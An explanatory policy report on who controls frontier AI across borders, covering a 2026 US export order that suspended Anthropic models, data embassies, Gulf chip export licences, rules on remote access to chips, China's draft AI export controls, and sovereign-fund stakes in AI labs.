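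The document was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export license. The Commerce Department can send one without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar foreigners everywhere from a product.

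Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Officials feared that such services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

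The order barred only foreigners from using the two models, but Anthropic suspended them for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address, a credit card and an internet connection in Ohio do not prove that someone is American. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

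The two sides disagree about what happened in the days before the letter. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it.

Anthropic and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it uncovered as minor. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Sacks presented the jailbreak as far more serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

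Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and it went offline there too, without any official having to enter a data center or ask a host state for permission. The machines kept running and could serve other models. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington was not targeting Europe, since users in America, France and Japan all lost the models. But only the US government could decide when the models came back.

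If Anthropic had resisted, the US government could have turned to the company's suppliers. Epoch AI lists two American companies, Amazon and Google, as the main providers of Anthropic's computing.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law clearly covers sending a controlled file abroad. But when someone uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the question and answer cross the border. The order's legality depends on whether the law counts the weights, the answers or the access itself as the export.

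Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

The answers might count too, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could meet that definition. But Lutnick's letter required a license for the models themselves, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and did not single out any category of answer.

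The remaining question is whether U.S. export controls cover remote access. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Answering a prompt probably releases nothing, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the user never sees the weights or the code. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access alone is not a release. The department also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

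The government's best reply is probably that access to a model can give away some of what its weights contain. In distillation, a rival lab sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The treatment of ordinary software weakens this argument, because the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from them to the source code.

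Even if access counts as an export, the order was very broad for its stated purpose. The military intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Anthropic could have tested the order itself by leaving the models on, but Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An order with a doubtful legal basis can still work if the company can't risk the penalties for being wrong.

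### What Washington got in return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations and exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had changed the product by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing time for government testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported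 that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Still, Washington had used its power to stop a model as a way to influence how the lab safeguards it, which a host state would find difficult.

The episode also strengthened a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. President Trump had ordered agencies to set up the scheme on June 2, ten days before the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

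Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress were uneasy about this and wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied and whether other models with similar abilities would face the same treatment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards. A government could restrict a model only if the model adds to what adversaries can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The broader standard would put most frontier models at risk of restriction, along with the services that people in other countries build on them.

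The home state's power has limits too. The Commerce Department had no comparable power over Moonshot, and an order cannot recall weights that a company has already published. Repeated shutdowns would also give foreign customers a reason to choose a lab from another country.

### Data embassies

Some governments try to settle in advance whose law applies in a data center. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first data embassy in 2017. After large cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, Estonia wanted copies of essential records, such as its land and population registers, kept where an invader could not reach them. Luxembourg provides space for them in a state-owned data center.

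Diplomatic law protects embassies and their archives, but it was not written for a server room without diplomats. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote the protection into a treaty. It makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's consent and may not seize the equipment.

This arrangement suits backups. As long as Estonia has working copies at home, Luxembourg could gain little by cutting the power. The host of a frontier cluster could gain more, because the tenant has no spare cluster.

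Saudi Arabia has proposed something much larger. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of "hub", each of which can be a whole data center or a separate part of one:

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law governs the data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | Treaty-like agreement between the two states |
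| Extended | A company | The partner government's | The same kind of agreement, plus a contract with the operator |
| Virtual | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | The customers' home state's | Approval from a Saudi regulator |

A private hub would have the strongest protection. Its data would be inviolable and its appointed staff would have legal immunity, according to Singh (2025) in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. In a virtual hub, courts in the customers' home country could issue binding orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

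The comment period for Saudi Arabia's draft hub law closed in May 2025. Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law, according to CMS's undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, so labs cannot rely on it yet.

### What the host still controls

A data embassy mainly limits the host's police and courts, and the Saudi draft leaves large exceptions to those limits. Officials could enter a hub in an emergency, and Singh's examples of emergencies include cybersecurity threats as well as fires and floods. If the hub runs a model that is good at hacking, this could give officials broad grounds to enter. Entry would also give them physical access to machines while they are running, when the encryption protecting a lab's weights is most vulnerable.

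The Saudi Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security, or if the two states no longer had diplomatic relations. According to Pinsent Masons, the law's protections would then continue for 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allowed it, so that the guest could move its data and services. A real embassy has stronger protection, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the host to respect and protect the premises, property and archives even after relations end, without a time limit.

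120 days is more than enough time to move data, and a lab could also finish a 90-day training run that had just begun. Moving the chips would be harder, because their owner would need a new building with enough power and cooling, and probably American permission to ship them to another country.

Electricity and water are harder to cover with a promise of immunity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, a 2026 tutorial, separates legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, which depends on physical resources such as power, water, land and fiber. A host can respect inviolability by staying out of the building, but it has to supply power every hour. In a shortage it must choose between the hub and its own households and factories, and if a cut looks like rationing, it may be hard to prove that it is a breach. According to Singh, Saudi Arabia would undertake to ensure a private hub's physical and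 operational integrity. For that commitment to be useful, the bilateral agreement would need to specify how many megawatts the host must supply, the hub's priority in a shortage and what the host pays if it fails to deliver. Backup generators help for a while, but the hub would still depend on the host's roads for fuel.

Police protection has the same weakness. The guest needs the host's police to keep intruders and saboteurs away, but those police could also close the road to the site without entering it. The guest government could not send its own police in response, but it could protest, retaliate or, if the agreement provided for it, seek arbitration.

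A hub agreement also cannot bind a state that has not signed it. Suppose a French company keeps its data in a virtual hub that belongs to the Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company. Under the draft, French law would govern the data, and Saudi Arabia would keep its right to intervene. If the American parent controlled the data, a US court could still order the parent under the CLOUD Act to produce it. If the French company had used the hub to run Fable 5, it would have lost access to the model on June 12, as everyone else did.

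## Chip export licenses and who gets the computing time

The United States can set conditions for a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh without a treaty by attaching them to the chips. Anyone shipping advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia needs an export license, unless American rules exempt the buyer.

### How a license binds the buyer

The seller normally applies for the license, not the host government. Nvidia, or a company that builds servers around its chips, tells the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it wants to ship, who will receive it and who will use it. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. American law covers the chips even though Taiwanese factories make them, because the foreign direct product rule extends export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology or software.

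License conditions can cover much more than where the chips go. For some chip sales to China, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures and that an independent tester in the United States has verified the chips' performance. Other licenses require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For data centers that expect many shipments, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets BIS vet the site in advance instead of licensing each shipment.

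A license can also limit who uses the chips remotely, which export law itself did not do until November 2026. The Commerce Department's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services had left rented computing power outside export control, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent American chips in another country unless the chips' export license forbade it.

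These conditions still apply after delivery. The chips remain subject to American export law wherever they are, so the owner may need permission to send them to another country or transfer them to another company in the same one. If the owner breaks the conditions, the United States can impose fines, bring criminal charges or blacklist the company. But a license does not let American officials switch off chips that are already running, or enter a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent. Their most useful threat is to refuse the next shipment. This works best on a buyer that is still expanding, and it regains some force whenever Nvidia releases a better chip.

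### G42 drops Huawei

The UAE came under the American chip license requirement in 2023. The controls of October 2022 were aimed mainly at China. A year later, BIS extended them to dozens of other countries in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The wider rule covered Country Group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which included the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

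G42, the Emirati company now building the Abu Dhabi campus, had bought servers and other data center equipment from China's Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out these purchases, according to Fortune (2023). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

The two governments backed the investment with a binding agreement that gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). G42 agreed to checks that American officials could not carry out on their own authority.

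### The diffusion rule and the campus deal

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, and countries under an American arms embargo still could not buy them. Each country in the middle group, which included the UAE, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027. Operators approved by BIS could import more. The 200-megawatt first stage of Stargate UAE has about five times the basic allowance.

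The rule also required licenses for the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Two days later, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

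The 2023 license requirement stayed in force after the diffusion rule ended, and approvals came slowly. In October 2025 the administration approved exports to a limited set of companies and reportedly left G42 out. G42 responded that it had the protocols to house and own such chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

In November the US Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Based on TrendForce's estimate of server power, 35,000 chips would draw about 68 megawatts, roughly a third of what the first stage of Stargate UAE can supply.

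The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS said it would monitor. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the government to publish these requirements, partly so that other countries would know what to expect. G42 said its chips would come under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

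In February 2026 G42 went further and promised American policymakers a continuous view of how it used the chips. According to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026), the system would include cryptographic tracking and checks on each chip's location. A common way to check location is for a trusted server to send a request that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers from the server. This test can reveal a smuggled chip but not a Chinese customer using the chip from abroad. G42's system is supposed to detect such customers too. If it works, the US government may know more about who uses these clusters than many host governments know about data centers in their own countries.

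By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, and no one had published its size, according to Just Security. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

On July 10, 2026, BIS considerably eased American export controls for the UAE. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the country's support for American military operations, including Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

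Accounts of the rule differ widely. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, which could now buy millions of chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the UAE. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

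The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, explains much of the disagreement. It takes the UAE off the missile technology list and adds it to Country Group A:5, alongside many of America's closest allies. BIS does not enforce the chip license requirement against other countries in that group. For the UAE, however, the rule keeps the requirement and exempts only certain buyers:

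| Buyer in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
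| Any other company | Yes | Can ask to join the list, with a decision due within 30 days |

A shipment is exempt only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. The American companies' approval also covers their subsidiaries. G42's entry lists only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, so it is less clear whether Khazna, the subsidiary developing Stargate UAE, is covered.

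Just Security is right about how many chips the approved buyers can get, since the rule sets no limit. The rule also does not repeat the security conditions of the November 2025 licenses. The list of approved buyers is short, as Morgan Lewis says, and G42's approval lasts only 270 days. G42 can keep the chips it receives in that time, so it has a good reason to take delivery early.

The rule is inconsistent about what happens in April. Its explanatory text says G42 and Core42 must apply for a new approval if they do not "become U.S. companies" by then. But under the regulation itself, the approval expires on that date unless BIS announces otherwise, even if they have become U.S. companies. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule also doesn't define "U.S. companies."

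Approved buyers must still follow part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts dangerous uses and users. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists this requirement among the points exporters could overlook, and it became much more important in November.

Saudi Arabia did not get similar treatment, so Humain still needs licenses. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same status, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other Gulf states and partners.

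### Chinese customers in other countries' data centers

In July, Just Security warned that the UAE rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were conditions of licenses that G42 no longer needed. That was a serious gap at the time. In November, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license to supply chips to any data center, wherever it is, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Because this requirement is in part 744, it should apply to G42 despite the July exemption.

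The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data center with no Chinese customers later takes one on and exceeds the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already had Chinese customers when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS judges applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It is equivalent to at most 300 of the chips in Stargate UAE, or about four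 servers.

With 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster at the threshold has a rated speed of 12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1.5 million trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilization:

1.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

A Chinese lab with that much computing would need 193 days to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than five years to reach California's 10²⁶. The limit therefore prevents frontier training at any one site. BIS also counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder for a customer to split a training run between them.

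The rule will be harder to enforce. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users, and these run on the same kinds of chips. Operators seldom see a customer's code or data, so they may have trouble telling whether the customer's work is exempt. They also have to find out who ultimately owns the customer, which a shell company can hide.

Besides relying on operators, BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower export status. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own sites there if the exporter files certain reports.

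### Making G42 American

The April deadline gives G42 a reason to change its owners. By July 2026, Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners, according to Just Security. That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

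On September 4, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake in the company to American companies. According to TNW's account of the report, the options were an American majority shareholder or a new company established in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. The stakes already held by American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, are evidently not enough.

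Washington could give G42 direct orders if it were incorporated in the United States. If G42 stayed an Emirati company with American majority owners, Washington would have to work through those owners, as it tried to do with Dresser France in 1982. The UAE could then order G42 to disobey them. Washington's influence would also depend on who appoints the managers. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42 now, could sell most of the shares and still run the company if his remaining shares carried extra votes.

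The sale would be a large concession for the UAE. The campus would remain on Emirati territory, but its builder would be subject to American law, and the country would lose control of its leading AI company in return for chips it might otherwise get under ordinary licenses. Those licenses would again come with conditions and delays, and TNW argues that no operator can finance a campus of several gigawatts on permissions that keep expiring.

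### What each side gave and got

By July 2026 the two sides had made a series of exchanges:

| When | The UAE and G42 gave | The United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | G42 dropped Huawei equipment and accepted Microsoft's audits | Government backing for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment |
| May 2025 | A promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure | Support for the campus and, reportedly, up to 500,000 chips a year |
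| November 2025 | Security and reporting commitments | Licenses for up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
| February–April 2026 | A plan to let American officials monitor chip use | A renewed commitment to supply chips, subject to "demonstrable security compliance" |
| July 2026 | A renewed investment promise and, reportedly, American ownership of G42 | License-free chips for listed buyers and easier access to military and space technology |

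The American statement of early 2026 comes from Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its trade minister said in July that the country was ahead of schedule. Some of the bargain is not about AI. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) connects the July rule to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran.

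A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business of the Trump family, shortly before President Trump returned to office. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, rejected the suggestion at a hearing in February, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No one has established that the investment influenced the approvals, but if it did, some of the payment for American chips went to the president's family rather than to the country.

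### Whether Washington kept its leverage

Washington arguably kept the upper hand. G42 gave up its Chinese supplier, accepted American auditors and may now give up its Emirati nationality, in exchange for permissions that Washington can let expire. The July rule also keeps every other Emirati company under the license requirement. BIS can change the list quickly because export control rules of this kind are exempt from the usual public notice and comment.

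The Middle East Institute sees the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the side with more computing power can build and deploy better models. It argues that chips in Abu Dhabi strengthen the United States if American companies use them and the UAE stays out of China's technology network. Refusing to sell them, it says, would leave cheap Gulf energy unused or, eventually, available to Huawei.

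Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over compute, one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, for very little. It finds no new Emirati security commitments in July and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. Washington now has less information about the chips and less legal authority over them, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. The November rule partly answers this criticism by restoring legal limits on Chinese remote use, but it doesn't restore the security and reporting conditions in the earlier licenses. The monitoring system also now depends more on G42's cooperation.

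The July rule leaves Washington with a great deal of leverage over G42, at least until April 2027, because the company needs many more chips for the campus. Washington has less leverage over the Emirati government, whose ministries and armed forces can import chips without a license, with no limit on numbers and no expiry date. Washington could change this by amending the rule, but it would have to single out a military partner, and it has no scheduled occasion to do so.

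Washington's leverage over any buyer comes from future chips. The policy therefore looks best if American officials use the April deadline to get commitments that last after G42 has its chips, such as audits and access rights. If they extend the approval without asking for anything, Just Security's criticism will be much harder to answer.

### How the campus divides its computing time

The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would give G42 100,000 and American companies 400,000. By TrendForce's estimate, 500,000 GB300s need about 970 megawatts, so the UAE would have to build almost a gigawatt of data centers every year to use them all. Buildings for only 200 megawatts were finished by December 2026, so construction was a tighter limit than the quota. The July rule sets no quota.

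The division of chips between Emirati and American companies also doesn't determine who gets the computing time. G42 can buy chips and rent them to OpenAI, as it seems to be doing at Stargate UAE. Those chips would count toward the Emirati fifth even while running an American company's models. Microsoft could likewise rent chips from the American share to an Emirati ministry. Working out how much computing time the UAE gets would require reading the contracts between owners, operators and tenants.

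In September 2025, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing space at the campus but had not yet agreed to anything, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Google and Microsoft were the furthest along in the talks. A host in this position may have the chips and electricity but still depend on foreign customers to pay for them.

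Under OpenAI for Countries, a program launched in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help governments build data centers at home and provide their citizens with versions of ChatGPT suited to local needs. In return, partner countries would invest in OpenAI's wider Stargate network. The UAE was the first partner, and OpenAI announced that the country would make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI also promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, and said that other users in northern Europe would get the surplus capacity.

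A promise of "priority" for local users might mean reserving a fixed number of chips for them, merely putting their jobs ahead of others when the cluster is busy, or letting them buy time at the market price before anyone else. The last is of little use to a university that can't afford that price. A host that wants to enforce the promise needs a contract that specifies a number of chip-hours, a price and a penalty.

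MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor that also owns stakes in AI labs, is helping to pay for a large campus near Paris with Mistral, the leading French AI lab. Just Security describes the site as "anchored" by Mistral. An anchor tenant commits early to a large block of capacity, which makes the site easier to finance, and normally gets priority use of that block in return. Abu Dhabi's money may therefore secure computing time for a French lab before it secures any for an Emirati one. MGX would get a share of the profits, but it would need a separate clause in the investment agreement to get computing time.

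### Reserved time, model access and weights

When a government announces that a deal gives it "access to AI", it may have reserved time on a cluster, an account with a model provider, or a copy of a model's weights. These benefits give it very different degrees of independence:

| What the government has | What it can do | Who can stop it | What it keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing time | Train a model, or run one whose weights it has | The operator or the host state | Its data and any weights it saved elsewhere |
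| Access to a model | Send requests and receive answers | The lab, the lab's home state or the cloud provider | The answers |
| A usable copy of the weights | Run, study and retrain the model on suitable chips | Nobody can recall the copy, but others can restrict its chips | A model that slowly falls behind newer ones |

Reserved computing time is most useful to a state with skilled engineers. A tenth of the chips in the first stage of Stargate UAE could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in 90 days, more than California's threshold for a frontier model. But a ministry that reserved this much computing would still need training data, software and people who know how to use them. The UAE has some of these, and its Technology Innovation Institute trained the Falcon family of models.

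Access to a model requires much less expertise than reserved computing time, but it is easier to lose. The American order of June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models in every country at once, including countries with plenty of chips. A government with reserved computing time could have kept using it, but only to run models whose weights it already had or could get.

American export law still treats model weights less strictly than chips. The diffusion rule's control on closed weights never came into use, and the November 2026 rule removed the export classification created for it, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June, but in practice the lab is the main obstacle for a government that wants the weights. A lab can put an encrypted copy on servers in Abu Dhabi to answer local requests without giving the UAE a copy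 it can use.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a license to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

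The draft separates access to a model from possession of its weights. A foreign government could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet while the weights stayed in China under Chinese law. If it wanted the developer to install the model in a local data center, Beijing could refuse or set conditions. The American order of June went further by requiring a license for foreigners to use Anthropic's models at all.

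China's draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The final list could be narrower or broader. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

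The exemption gives a host state a partial way around both suppliers. The state can download the published weights of a Chinese model and run them at home, and neither Beijing nor Washington can take that copy back. But a popular service needs a large cluster, and Huawei does not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. So a government that chooses a Chinese model to depend less on American labs will probably still need American permission for the chips that run it.

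## What a government gains by owning part of an AI lab

A lab that will not give a government its weights may still sell that government shares. State-owned funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Qatar have bought stakes in frontier labs. Their influence depends on the rights attached to their shares, which differ between investors.

### The rights in a share

A shareholder's most basic right is a claim on profits, through dividends or a higher share price. This makes the government's fund richer but gives it no way to change a model. A state with billions of dollars in a lab's stock also has a reason to oppose rules that would delay the lab's releases, including the state's own rules.

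Voting shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes, but they do not vote on training runs or release dates. A majority could elect directors who would, say, shorten safety testing to release models sooner, but a holder of 1 percent could change the result only if the vote was already close.

A board seat is usually more useful to a government than a small block of shareholder votes. Directors hear about release plans, security breaches and computing budgets before the public does, and one director can decide the outcome when the others split evenly. A fund's nominee could press for stricter protection of the model weights, or for an early launch in the fund's home country. But directors owe their legal duties to the company, so the nominee could not lawfully pass the company's secrets to a government.

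A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote, and the board can usually ask the observer to leave during sensitive discussions. Many large investors in private companies have no seat and get only information rights, typically to regular accounts and a budget. Those might show what a lab spends on security, but not how it trains a model. A fund could bargain for more, such as safety test results or prompt notice of a theft. These contractual rights usually end when a company lists its shares, and American securities rules then discourage the company from telling one investor important news before the rest.

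Investors in private companies also often get vetoes over a sale of the company or an issue of new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. These vetoes protect the investor's money and seldom cover the product, but a fund could still approve a deal it could veto in return for something else it wanted. A veto over publishing model weights or moving them abroad would affect AI directly, but a lab with other sources of money has little reason to grant one.

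An investor can also refuse to buy shares in the next funding round, and it needs no special right for that. A lab that raises money every few months may soften a policy to keep a large investor interested, even if the investor never asks. This influence could affect where the lab builds data centers, which governments it sells to or what it says about export controls, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

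Investors can get much more when a company needs them, as Microsoft did with its board seat and audit rights at G42. Foreign funds buying into American labs have a reason to ask for less, because governments review such investments more closely when they come with board seats or access to sensitive technology.

### What the funds own

MGX, founded by G42 and the state fund Mubadala, has backed three rival labs. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* lists its main investments. Singapore has two state investors, GIC and Temasek. GIC paid more than $4.5 billion for its stake of about 1 percent in Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

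| Fund | Main known investments in frontier labs |
|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic: co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round and bought more in the public offering. OpenAI: co-led a $122 billion round. xAI: joined a $20 billion round |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic: several rounds from 2025, including as a co-leader of the $65 billion round |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic: joined the $65 billion round |
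| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic: joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 and the $30 billion round. xAI: joined the $20 billion round |

The funds' own stakes are hard to work out from the round totals, because dozens of investors share each round. MGX's stake in Anthropic is easier to estimate. MGX said it had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, 2026, their first day of trading. The stake must be worth more than the gain, so MGX owns at least 206 million shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), which implies that there are about 13.3 billion shares in total and that MGX owns at least 1.5 percent of them.

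Some of these investors say they provide more than money. *'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026) reports that GIC says its partnership with Anthropic extends beyond financial backing and that it intends to stay invested. MGX said the $65 billion round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" as well as more computing. Neither statement describes any decision-making rights.

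Before Anthropic went public, outside investors had one formal route onto its board. Holders of voting preferred shares, which investors in private companies usually buy, elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post. The charter also gave that director a say over some issues of new stock, and loops suspects that an investors' rights agreement, then still private, gave the director further powers. None of the six directors named in the post works for a sovereign fund.

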